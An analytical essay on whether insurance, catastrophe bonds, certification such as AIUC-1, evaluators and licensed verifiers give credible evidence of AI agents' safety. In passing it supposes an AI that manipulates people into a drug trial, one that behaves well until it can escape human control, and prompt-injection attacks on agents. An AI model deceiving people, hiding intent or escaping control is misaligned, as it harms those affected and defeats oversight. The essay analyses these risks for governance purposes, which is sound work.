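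Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion a year in the relevant premiums and charges $12 million for $1.2 billion of terrorism cover. Without government help, it would break even if the chance of a total loss were 1 per cent. With that help, it pays a $200 million deductible (20 per cent of those premiums) and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, or $400 million in all, so it would break even at a 3 per cent chance. Victims are more likely to be paid, but the insurer's willingness to sell at that price is weaker evidence that a total loss is unlikely.

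The requirement to offer cover weakens the evidence further, because an insurer must quote a price even to a client it would rather refuse. A reader would need to see that price to judge how much the cover counts as evidence.

A government could charge developers in advance for the share of the risk it bears. Trout suggests that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might eventually help it set the price. The price could give some indication of how severe the harms might be, since a government can pay for far larger harms than insurers can. But the officials who set the price would not lose their own money if it was too low, and developers would lobby them to reduce it.

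### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond avoids the problem of a validator that can't pay, because investors hand over the money before anything goes wrong. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI developers:

1. Investors buy the bond, and a separate company created for the purpose holds their money in safe assets.
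2. The developer pays the investors a yearly return, called the coupon.
3. If a catastrophe meets the bond's definition, which is known as its trigger, some or all of the money goes towards the damage.
4. If no such catastrophe happens, the investors get their money back when the bond matures.

AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose an average of 2 per cent of their money a year, and would want a coupon that covers this loss plus a margin of four to six times as much, or 10 to 14 per cent in total. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million. AI Frontiers estimates that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, particularly if regulators required developers to take part.

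A 12 per cent coupon shows only that investors expect to lose less than about 12 per cent a year on average. On existing catastrophe bonds, investors have demanded roughly two to five times the expected loss. If they wanted the same from an AI bond, a 12 per cent coupon would imply an expected loss of roughly 2.4 to 6 per cent a year.

AI bonds would probably need a larger margin, however, because AI shares would fall in the same catastrophe. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. An investor who did so might accept a lower coupon for the same danger, so a fall in coupons would not necessarily mean that AI had become safer. AI Frontiers also argues that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would suggest a higher risk than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they didn't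 understand the trigger.

The choice of trigger determines what the bond vouches for and who decides whether the investors lose their money.

| Trigger | Who decides | Main weakness as evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Damages awarded by a court | Judges and juries | Cases take years, and some harms have no legal remedy |
| A measured event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources | Whoever holds the measurements | The event may happen without harm, or harm without the event |
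| AI-related losses across the industry | Whoever adds up the losses | The bond's price depends on rivals' accidents too |

AI Frontiers suggests a combination in which a measured event moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it. The developer would probably hold most of the evidence about the event. The developer would want the bond to pay if victims were already suing, but might prefer to keep quiet if nobody else had noticed the event. The bond would therefore need an independent judge with access to the developer's records.

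AI Frontiers would also tie each developer's coupon to a safety index built on the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. If a formula sets the coupon, it contains no information beyond the index. The bond's trading price would reflect investors' own opinion. If a bond with a face value of $100 traded at $90 soon after its sale, that would suggest investors thought the index had underestimated the danger. But if investors relied on the index as heavily as mortgage investors relied on ratings, the price would add no independent judgment.

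Even an accurate bond price would be a poor measure of severity, because investors in a $500 million bond lose $500 million whether the damage is $500 million or $100 billion. Developers could sell further bonds that paid out only after larger losses, and readers could compare the prices as they would for layers of insurance. But this would require far more money than AI Frontiers expects the market to attract at first.

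### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil proposes to charge developers for catastrophic risks while they can still pay. If an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would make the developer compensate the victims and pay punitive damages for the risk it had created. Weil gives the example of an AI system that struggles to recruit patients for a drug trial and manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The harm is limited, but it shows that the system deceives people to complete its task.

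Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, and 100 near misses happen for every catastrophe. If courts charge $10 billion for each near miss, the developer's average payments equal the average damage from catastrophes. The payments also rise with severity, because a court that expected a $2 trillion catastrophe would charge $20 billion.

The proposal could make an insurer's endorsement much more informative. If the yearly chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe is one in 10,000, the chance of a near miss is one in 100. An insurer that covered the punitive damages in full would then expect to pay $100 million a year, so it could not profitably sell that cover for $5 million. Near misses would also test the insurer's judgment sooner, although the average wait at these rates would still be about 100 years, compared with 10,000 years for a catastrophe.

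American law makes this difficult. Some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers cover punitive damages, so in those states the threat would affect only the developer. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation paid to victims. A near miss that caused victims $5 million in harm might therefore lead to less than $50 million in punitive damages, far below the $10 billion in the example. Congress could not remove that limit by passing a law, because it comes from the Constitution.

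Weil accepts that the method also needs plenty of near misses. If courts see 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for a catastrophe up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, or $20 trillion if that loss is $20 billion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the maximum falls to $200 billion. An AI system that behaved well until it could escape human control might give no warning, and developers would have a strong reason to hide near misses that could cost them billions.

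Courts would have to estimate how large a catastrophe each near miss could have become, and they would probably ask evaluators to help. Weil wants researchers to develop better methods for making these estimates. Even if insurers never paid for a near miss, the verdicts would create a public record of which systems had nearly caused a catastrophe. A buyer could then check whether an evaluator had approved those systems, without waiting for a catastrophe to happen.

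## How today's AI insurers, certifiers and evaluators measure up

The retailer can't wait for court verdicts to learn which validators deserve trust. In late 2026, the sales agent's developer may well offer the retailer an AIUC-1 certificate, perhaps with an insurance policy attached. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup that launched publicly in July 2025, wrote the AIUC-1 standard and also arranges the insurance. Its founders argue that the insurance keeps the certificates trustworthy, so AIUC is an unusually direct test of whether money at risk makes an endorsement credible.

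### From the standard to the certificate

AIUC updates the standard every quarter. Its co-founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, explained how they developed it in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host had invested in AIUC. They said they asked more than 500 people at companies that deploy AI what worried them, and based the tests on real incidents and published research. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* counts 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory. The controls cover privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

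Limebear works for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. ElevenLabs holds an AIUC-1 certificate and helps write the standard's requirements for voice agents. It probably knows better than most how voice agents fail, but it also has a reason to favour tests that its own agents pass.

According to Kvist, much of the standard is about disclosure, so that a hospital and a retailer can each decide what risk to accept. A certificate may therefore mean that the developer tested for leaks and reported the results, not that leaks are rarer than some fixed level, so the retailer needs to read the full report.

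AIUC also decides which firms may audit against its standard. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional approval, lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other AIUC-1 auditors. Outside bodies accredit the firms that certify against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 has no such outside check, and that the developer chooses its own auditor.

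The auditor reviews the developer's policies and controls, while AIUC attacks the agent itself. It is less clear who makes the final decision. Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, states that AIUC issues it after reviewing the auditor's work and its own tests. Schellman describes the same division of labour. If AIUC makes the final decision, a strict auditor protects the retailer only to the extent that AIUC acts on the auditor's findings.

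The developer pays AIUC a yearly fee, which Kvist indicated runs from five to six figures in dollars. AIUC retests the agent every quarter, but in its submission it recommended that banks reassess an agent after any material change, such as a new model, tool or permission. Unless AIUC applies the same rule to its own certificates, a developer could switch models the day after a test and the agent wouldn't be retested for three months.

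### What the tests can show

Kvist said that some agents fail against up to 25 per cent of certain attacks in the first round, and that fixes often cut the failure rate by 90 per cent. After such a fix, an agent that started at 25 per cent would still fail against one attack in forty. If attacks succeed independently, someone who tries forty has a 64 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

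AIUC helps developers make the fixes. This may make agents safer, much as boiler inspectors made boilers safer by insisting on repairs, but it also means that AIUC grades changes it recommended. A developer may also learn to block the test attacks without blocking new ones. The podcast's host mentioned research in which human attackers eventually defeated every defence they faced. Kvist accepted that testing had no clear stopping point, and expected the amount of testing to depend on how much assurance buyers would pay for.

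Zeltser adds that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the developer decides which product, tools and data the certificate covers. A retailer should therefore check that the certified agent is the one it is buying, with the same model version and access to customer records. Developers can also meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone.

### The ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026, ElevenLabs became the first company with an AIUC-1-backed insurance policy for voice agents. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. ElevenLabs announced that its agents had undergone 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but did not say how many they had failed.

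That is about 417 tests per category if they are spread evenly. Even if the agents passed every test for leaks, their true failure rate could be as high as 7 in 1,000 attacks, by the rule of thumb used earlier. Ordinary customers rarely attack an agent, so leaks per conversation should be much rarer. But ElevenLabs says its technology powers more than three million agents, so there could still be many failures.

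The announcement attributes the cover to "leading insurers" without naming them, and gives no premium, limit or exclusions. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's claim that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, but ElevenLabs may have bought less. The limit greatly affects the insurer's threshold. If the premium were $500,000 and half of leaks led to payment, the threshold would be 2 per cent with a $50 million limit and 100 per cent with a $1 million limit.

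A platform's customers might also have to share one policy limit. If one flaw harmed 1,000 of them and the whole policy paid $50 million, each would get $50,000. Limebear reports that companies building on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75 per cent of the certification requirements already met. An Italian property website got its agent certified in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. Reusing working safeguards is efficient, but one weak safeguard could affect many certified agents at once.

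### Whose money is at risk

AIUC does not plan to pay claims itself. In the podcast, Dattani said it would become a managing general agent, with established insurers supplying the capital. They would tie AIUC's pay to their profit on the policies, so it would earn much less, or nothing, after large losses. Kvist added that insurers would stop working with AIUC if losses were heavy, putting AIUC out of business.

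*AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, also says that AIUC earns commission and is not a licensed insurer. It names Beazley as one of the insurers behind the policies but gives no source. Neither the founders' interview nor the ElevenLabs announcement names any insurer, so the retailer would have to check the policy itself.

AIUC therefore has something to lose, but how much depends on how badly one bad endorsement would damage the company. Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* reports that AIUC's 2025 funding round valued it at $57.43 million. Suppose AIUC earns $100,000 for a certificate and $300,000 in commission on the policy, and half of leaks are traced and lead to a payout. If one such leak would destroy the company, its threshold is $0.4 million / (0.5 × $57.43 million), or about 1.4 per cent. If the leak would reduce the company's value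 by only 5 per cent, the threshold is about 28 per cent.

The higher figure is probably more accurate for an ordinary leak, because insurers expect some claims and rarely drop an agent over one. A run of losses would be far more dangerous to AIUC. It therefore has a good reason to keep its average standard high, but less reason to refuse any particular client. Its insurers could give it a stronger reason to refuse individual clients by requiring it to repay commission from earlier years after a large loss. It is unclear from public accounts of the arrangement whether they do.

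### The criticism and the founders' reply

Zeltser compares AIUC with the rating agencies that issuers pay. AIUC writes the standard, tests the agent, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. According to Zeltser, the security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this combination creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more if the standard becomes popular, if more developers pass, and if more of them then buy insurance.

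Kvist answers that Moody's had no direct financial stake in its ratings beyond trust, whereas losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. He cites Underwriters Laboratories as a successful tester that insurers created.

The reply is partly right, because AIUC could lose its commission on the whole group of policies, while Moody's kept its fee when a mortgage security failed. But a lost commission is only lost income, and the insurers that backed Underwriters Laboratories would have had to pay for the fires themselves.

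The reply also depends on developers buying the insurance. AIUC sells the certificate separately, so a developer can buy it without a policy. If that developer's agent leaks, no AIUC-backed insurer pays a claim and AIUC loses no commission, so only its reputation is at stake, as with Moody's. LRQA, which has partnered with AIUC, names UiPath and Intercom as early adopters alongside ElevenLabs. A retailer that sees a certificate from any such company should ask whether the company also bought a policy.

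Even where there is a policy, the insurer may do more to discipline AIUC than the commission does. An insurer that checks AIUC's tests and can reject a client has up to the full policy limit to lose. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that AIUC planned at launch to tie the price and availability of cover to audit results. If AIUC published how much each developer's audit results changed that developer's premium, buyers could see whether the tests distinguish good agents from bad ones.

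Kvist and Dattani also described policies that pay an agreed sum, such as $1 million, as soon as an agent misbehaves in a defined way. This would remove most disputes over claims. With a premium of $30,000, the insurer's threshold would be 3 per cent if it always paid and 6 per cent if it paid half the time.

### Investors and partners

Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, led AIUC's $15 million first round through the fund NFDG. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, lists Emergence, Terrain and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among the other investors. Cosmos Ventures is also a backer, according to Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*. AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026, according to Neely (2026) in *AIUC $40m*.

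Kvist used to work at Anthropic, and Dattani said that a senior member of Anthropic's security staff was deeply involved in shaping the standard. None of this shows that AIUC favours Anthropic, and Mann's stake may be small. But many agents run on Anthropic's models, and a warning about those models could hurt an AIUC investor who has a much larger interest in Anthropic. A retailer could ask AIUC to publish average test results for agents built on each company's models, and to have an outside firm repeat some of the tests.

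Large buyers of AI have also helped to write the standard. Dattani mentioned JPMorgan Chase and the software company Confluent, and Sensiba reports a consortium of more than 250 security leaders. Buyers are a useful counterweight because they suffer when an agent leaks data, but they are less likely to press for tests of harm to third parties. Kvist said that checks on whether an agent could help with large cyberattacks were the most contentious part of the standard, and that some buyers might find them excessive. AIUC included them anyway because one disaster could set back the whole industry.

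In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance, but its statement of interest does not mention insurance commissions. AIUC also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence". This warning applies to AIUC itself, because a flaw in its test library would affect both its certificates and the prices of its policies.

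### Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. The seller of an AI system promises a measurable result, such as catching 95 per cent of fraudulent payments, and Munich Re covers the cost if the system falls short. Munich Re has its own capital at risk, and because both sides can measure the result, payment for a shortfall should be fairly certain.

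This makes Munich Re's cover good evidence only about the promised result. A sales agent could answer 95 per cent of questions correctly and still leak an address. The retailer would need a separate guarantee about leaks, but few sellers can measure leaks well enough to offer one.

Armilla, a Canadian company founded in 2020, sells liability cover instead. Lloyd's' *Armilla AI* describes it as a managing general agent and coverholder, so it can issue policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. The insurer Chaucer leads the group that supplies the capital. According to CIR Magazine's *Armilla and Chaucer partner on groundbreaking AI cover*, the policy covers claims and legal costs when hallucinations, declining performance or other departures from expected behaviour cause harm.

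The phrase "expected behaviour" could determine whether the policy pays after a leak. If Armilla's assessment found that an agent gave wrong answers 5 per cent of the time, a single wrong answer might count as expected. The retailer should ask whether the policy covers one serious mistake by an agent that performs normally overall.

Chaucer also sponsored Armilla and supported its development after the two met through a Lloyd's programme for startups, according to InsurTech Analyst's *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch pioneering AI liability insurance*. This tie is less worrying than a developer's investment in its own certifier would be, because Chaucer loses money if Armilla approves dangerous systems.

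Testudo, a newer firm in the same market, insures companies that use generative AI against lawsuits over what it produces. AgentInsured, a market guide with no named author, gives Testudo's limit as $9.25 million and also lists a $25 million limit that appears to be Armilla's. Both figures need confirmation from better sources. Because Testudo insures the users of AI, its willingness to cover a retailer would partly reflect how carefully the retailer supervises the agent.

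A record of paid claims would help buyers more than any of these descriptions, but none of the three companies is known to have published one. The products are new, and Munich Re's older cover mostly concerns measurable performance. So buyers can't yet tell whether the insurers judge AI agents well, or how often they dispute claims.

### What an exclusion reveals

Other insurers are sending the opposite signal. Most ordinary business policies did not mention AI until recently, and Kvist argued that insurers had not priced it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, likewise finds that insurers' exposure to AI agents is largely unpriced in existing policies. In July 2026, Rosanes warned in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that disputes over such policies might already be forming.

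Many insurers have responded by excluding AI. ISO, an organisation that drafts standard wordings for American insurers (unrelated to the body behind ISO 42001), introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One wording removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation and some copyright claims. A narrower one removes cover only for advertising injury. For directors' and professional liability policies, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI.

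State regulators often have to approve new policy wording, but approval only lets an insurer use it. So the number of insurance groups that have filed AI exclusions, more than 60, doesn't measure how dangerous insurers think AI is.

An insurer can sensibly exclude a risk even if the danger is small. Suppose a shop pays $5,000 a year for a liability policy with a $1 million limit. Its insurer thinks the shop's chatbot adds between a 0.05 and a 2 per cent yearly chance of a full loss, an average cost of $500 to $20,000 a year. An assessment that narrowed the range might cost $10,000, twice the premium, so the insurer would rather exclude the chatbot.

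Exclusions also protect insurers from correlated losses, so an insurer could consider each client fairly safe and still refuse to cover all of them.

What a buyer can infer from an insurer's refusal depends on the reason for it, as two shipping cases show. According to CSIS, tankers carrying Iranian oil could not unload at most major ports when they lost their liability insurance. Sanctions had caused that withdrawal, so it was not evidence that the ships were unsafe. In March 2026, by contrast, insurers withdrew war-risk cover for the strait those tankers used because ships there were in real danger.

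There is some evidence of real danger in AI too. Trout reports that AI-related losses have begun to reach major insurers' balance sheets, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that agents' abilities are growing faster than their reliability. But insurers are launching new products, so they must believe that some AI agents are safe enough to insure. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reports that the insurer Cowbell began selling separate liability cover for AI agents to small and medium-sized businesses in November 2026.

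Blanket exclusions therefore look more like a sign that insurers lack information and fear many claims at once than a sign that they think a typical agent is dangerous. They also don't help the retailer choose between agents. If an insurer adds an exclusion for one developer after inspecting its agent, that is much stronger evidence against the agent.

The price of removing an exclusion would be even more informative. If an insurer that expects to pay every valid claim offers to cover the shop's chatbot for an extra $600 a year, it must estimate the yearly chance of a $1 million loss at below 0.06 per cent. If it won't quote any price, it may know of a serious danger or may not have assessed the risk.

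Exclusions can make the remaining endorsements clearer. Baiju Devani, Armilla's technology chief, told Insurance Business in *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* that the gap between what insurers mean to cover and what they do cover is growing. A developer whose ordinary policy excludes AI has to buy a policy that names the risk to be covered for it. The retailer can then be more confident that an underwriter at least considered the risk.

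### Evaluators with no losses to pay

Government AI security institutes, METR and AVERI pay nothing if an AI system they have examined later causes harm. In the threshold model, this would make their endorsements worthless if they profited from endorsing systems. But none of them earns a fee for a favourable verdict, so the threat of minor damage to their reputation can be enough to keep them honest, as small penalties were for the auditors in Gujarat.

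They also seldom endorse anything outright. They typically report what a model did in a set of tests and leave others to decide whether it is safe enough to release. A reader can check such findings more easily than a general assurance, particularly if the evaluator publishes its methods. A rival laboratory can repeat METR's tests of the DeepSeek and Qwen models, though not its tests of unreleased models.

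Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, so losing a developer's goodwill would harm it less than it would harm a small company. Its staff can also work with classified information about weapons, which no commercial insurer could easily obtain. But the institute usually needs developers' consent to test unreleased models, and it is part of a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain. Readers would have more reason to trust a favourable finding if the institute had a legal right to test the model and a duty to publish the result.

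AVERI has little record of verdicts to judge. But in its pilot with Google, it hid the test questions from the developer. This limits the developer's opportunities to cheat, which makes an evaluator more credible even if it has no capital at stake.

Validators that appear separate may share people. Trout and colleagues list Dattani as a board member of METR and Kvist as a board member of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI. A METR report and an AIUC certificate rest on different tests, so the retailer can still learn from having both, but it should not treat them as fully independent opinions.

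The table compares these validators on the features that determine how much an endorsement is worth. The insurers with the most capital at risk disclose the least about their terms. None of the evaluators that publish the most has any capital at risk. "Unknown" means a buyer would have to ask about that feature.

| Validator | Loss it bears if wrong | Who chooses and pays | Sponsorship ties | Risk of many failures at once | Disclosure of terms |
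|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Medium: commission, reputation and possibly the company | Developer | Strong: clients help write the standard; an Anthropic co-founder invested | High: one standard and one test library | Partial: standard public, commission terms unknown |
| Insurers behind AIUC's policies | Potentially large: up to a claimed $50 million, less any reinsurance | Developer, through AIUC | Unknown | High within one platform, otherwise unknown | Poor: names, premiums, limits and exclusions unknown |
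| AIUC-1 auditors | Reputation; legal liability unknown | Developer | Medium: AIUC accredits them | Medium: all use the same standard | Partial: buyers can ask for the report |
| Munich Re | Large: the amount guaranteed | Seller of the AI system | Unknown | Unknown | Partial: type of cover public, individual terms unknown |
| Armilla | Reputation; share of losses unknown | Insured company | Medium: Chaucer sponsored it | Unknown | Partial: covered harms public, premiums unknown |
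| Insurers behind Armilla, led by Chaucer | Large: limit reportedly $25 million | Insured company, through Armilla | Medium: Chaucer supports Armilla | Unknown | Partial: lead insurer public, exclusions unclear |
| Testudo | Unknown; insurers behind it reportedly cover $9.25 million | Company using AI | Unknown | Unknown | Poor: few terms public |
| METR | Reputation and access only | Donors pay; developers grant access | Medium: free use of models; an AIUC founder on its board | Medium: reports share methods | Good, apart from redactions |
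| AVERI | Reputation only | Developers must cooperate; funding terms not compared | Medium: needs developers' help with tests | Unknown: short record | Partial: pilot described publicly |
| Government institutes | Reputation only | Taxpayers pay; developers usually grant access | Medium: governments want AI investment | Unknown | Mixed: some results stay private |

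## Rules that would put a verifier's own money at risk

AIUC, METR and the other validators working in 2026 negotiate their own terms with developers, but a legislature could set those terms instead. The main proposals differ on who would choose the verifier (a validator whose judgment the law relies on), who would pay it, and what it would lose by approving something dangerous. Most of them concern catastrophes at the largest developers, so the retailer would learn little from them about leaked addresses, but they matter a great deal to the strangers a catastrophe would hurt.

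To compare the designs, suppose a verifier must judge whether a leading developer has made a disaster costing over $1 billion sufficiently unlikely. Its fee is the same whatever it concludes, but a harsh verdict would cost it $20 million in future profit from the developer. If a disaster follows its approval, it has a 50 per cent chance of being blamed and losing its whole business, which is worth $100 million. Its endorsement threshold is therefore 20 / (0.5 × 100), or 40 per cent a year, so it has almost no financial reason to refuse anybody.

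### Licensed verification organizations

In the most widely discussed design, a government sets safety outcomes and licenses private independent verification organizations (IVOs) to certify that developers meet them. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) credits the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield with developing the idea as "regulatory markets", in which developers must pay for oversight from licensed private regulators. Dean Ball, who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, has argued for a version called "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation.

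Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, whereas private verifiers can stay close to the technology. They add that rules fixed in advance by a legislature go out of date, while competing verifiers can keep improving their tests. Fathom (2026) welcomed the federal FRONTIER Act as the most complete national framework yet for this kind of verification. It argued that the approach that will work is a "competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real ...". The government would hold them accountable by revoking the licence of any verifier whose work did not hold up in practice.

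Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026 with two more members of each party. According to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), they want to concentrate oversight on the few largest developers and have one national standard instead of differing state rules. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

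The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to soften bad news. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a correction.

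The developer would still choose the IVO. The bill also requires large developers to commission a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. It bans any financial interest between the auditor and the developer, and any payment for the audit that depends on its result. The bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to a new Under Secretary of Commerce.

An IVO would risk its licence but very little else. Nobody could sue it over a catastrophe unless it had engaged in wilful misconduct, and even then only over deaths and serious injuries. Following the rules would protect it from those suits too. This immunity has a limited effect on the verifier's incentives, because a small firm could never pay for a catastrophe anyway. If the verifier in the example holds another $30 million in assets, removing the immunity would lower its threshold from 40 to 31 per cent. Without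 immunity, verifiers might also refuse the work, as rating agencies did when Congress made them liable as experts.

The threat to the licence could be much more effective, because the government would not have to wait for a disaster. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, and could order extra assessments to check its findings. The verifier in the example gains $20 million from a lenient verdict and loses $100 million if the government catches it, so honesty is more profitable once the government catches more than one lenient verdict in five. An agency that re-checked a quarter of all verdicts and recognised four out of five lenient ones would catch one in five overall, which is the break-even point.

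Weil doubts that a government could do this. To tell whether a verifier was lenient, officials would need enough independence to resist powerful companies, and much of the expertise that private verifiers were supposed to provide because the government lacked it. But checking a sample, as in the Gujarat experiment, takes fewer experts than inspecting every developer. The harder problem is that an AI agency would be reviewing a verifier's judgment about a disaster that had not happened, so it could only give a second opinion.

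The bill could also make IVOs too cautious. After a failure, an IVO would keep its licence if it had pointed out the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. An IVO could therefore list every weakness it could think of. Readers might then learn to ignore the list, as bond investors paid less attention to downgrades after rating agencies became easier to sue.

California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have rewarded developers that met the standards of an accredited private organization with protection from lawsuits over harm. Weil objects that such protection replaces a broad reason to reduce risk with a narrow reason to do whatever earns the protection. The protection would also make a lenient verdict more valuable to the developer, which could then offer the verifier more business. The bill failed in the 2026 session.

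Connecticut passed a milder version in spring 2026. In a pilot lasting several years, its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A developer turned down by one IVO could try another, as bond issuers shopped for ratings, unless the department required developers to disclose refusals. The pilot could provide a record of verdicts to study, but for now the case for IVOs rests mainly on analogies with bank supervision and product testing.

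There may also be too few leading developers to need a market of verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework that would build up private assessors from scratch and points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories. It suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent at that scale.

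### Weil's compulsory insurance

Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and let the insurers do the verifying. An insurer could employ the same specialists as an IVO, or hire an independent firm that would then answer to a client with money at risk. Developers would get no immunity in return.

Weil thinks Underwriters Laboratories' tests stay rigorous, even though manufacturers pay for them, because the buyer of a product is usually the person it might injure. Customers would have less reason to insist on rigorous tests for dangers that mainly threaten strangers. This premise of Weil's argument is convincing for catastrophes but weaker for the sales agent, because the retailer would suffer from a leak and can demand proof before it buys.

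Weil then argues that insurers have to be accurate, because they lose money on claims if they charge too little and lose the client if they charge too much. But a client that can leave can choose its own verifier. Suppose it would cost an average of $20 million a year to cover a developer, and three insurers estimate the cost at $10 million, $20 million and $30 million. The developer buys from the first, which charges $12 million and loses an average of $8 million a year. The insurer soon notices if the claims are small and frequent, but it may look profitable for decades if they come from a $1 billion disaster that happens once in 50 years. Competition therefore favours optimistic insurers just as it favours optimistic IVOs, although the insurer eventually pays for its mistake and the IVO may never do so.

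Under Weil's proposal, the government would set the minimum cover and check insurers' solvency and conduct. Weil considers this fairly simple because officials wouldn't have to know which models are safe. They would still need some knowledge of how AI systems fail, though, to estimate how many of an insurer's policies one flawed model could trigger and therefore whether the insurer could pay. They would also have to decide which exclusions to allow, since a developer could otherwise meet the minimum with a policy that left out the worst dangers.

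Suppose the verifier in the example becomes the developer's insurer and sells it $500 million of cover for $40 million a year. It still hopes for $20 million in future profit, and it expects to pay out in half of disasters. Its threshold is (40 + 20) / (0.5 × 500), or 24 per cent, down from 40 per cent when it was an IVO.

It also has more reason to make the developer safer. Halving a 1 per cent yearly risk of disaster would save it an average of $1.25 million a year, compared with $250,000 for an IVO with only its $100 million business to lose.

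Weil accepts that private capital could not pay for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Weil would therefore apply the requirement to harms that private capital can cover and keep public oversight for larger ones. Weil would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and face court action over false ones.

Weil also expects insurers to reduce the largest risks indirectly, because better security, containment and monitoring would prevent both ordinary claims and catastrophes. Weil points to a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, caused by weakened safeguards and failed containment. The overlap is probably large for AI systems that escape control, but it is smaller for other dangers. For example, checking whether a model helps people build biological weapons prevents few everyday claims, so an insurer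 would have little financial reason to ask for the check.

Weil suggests that Congress could connect verification to insurance by amending the FRONTIER Act. The amendment would have to reverse part of the bill, because Weil wants verifiers to be liable for false assessments, but the bill protects them from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. An insurer that was also a licensed IVO might argue that this protection covered claims on its own policies.

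### Missing data, safeguards and lobbying

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can judge many AI risks. Self-driving cars are an exception, because crashes are frequent and hard to hide. But if a criminal uses an AI tool to find a weakness in a company's software and write an attack, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Experts also disagree about which safeguards work, so insurers could require the wrong ones, or symbolic ones that look good in a lawsuit.

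Weil replies that insurers have never waited for complete data. They covered satellite launches before there was any record of losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. They only need to set a price at which they are willing to take on the risk, and they can charge more where evidence is limited. The surcharge would act as a tax on opacity, since a developer could lower its premium by giving the insurer more information.

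These examples show that insurers will sell cover without good data, but not that their prices were accurate. Readers learn little about a developer from a price that includes a large margin for the insurer's own ignorance. Comparing an insurer's prices for different developers may be more useful. If it knows roughly equally little about two developers but charges one 6 per cent of the limit and the other 10 per cent, readers have some reason to think the second is more dangerous.

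AI also changes quickly, but Weil does not consider this a serious obstacle. Policies would last a year and cover a developer's operations as a whole, as workers' compensation does. A new frontier training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger a new assessment. The insurer would still have to learn of such changes in time, and would often depend on the developer to report them.

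Trout gives a more modest defence of pricing. Even if insurers can't distinguish careful developers from careless ones, they can charge more to those operating on a larger scale or in riskier industries. Developers would then have a reason to deploy less widely, though not to take more care with what they deploy. Insurers could also insist on particular protections, such as defences against hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent, without calculating exactly how much each one is worth.

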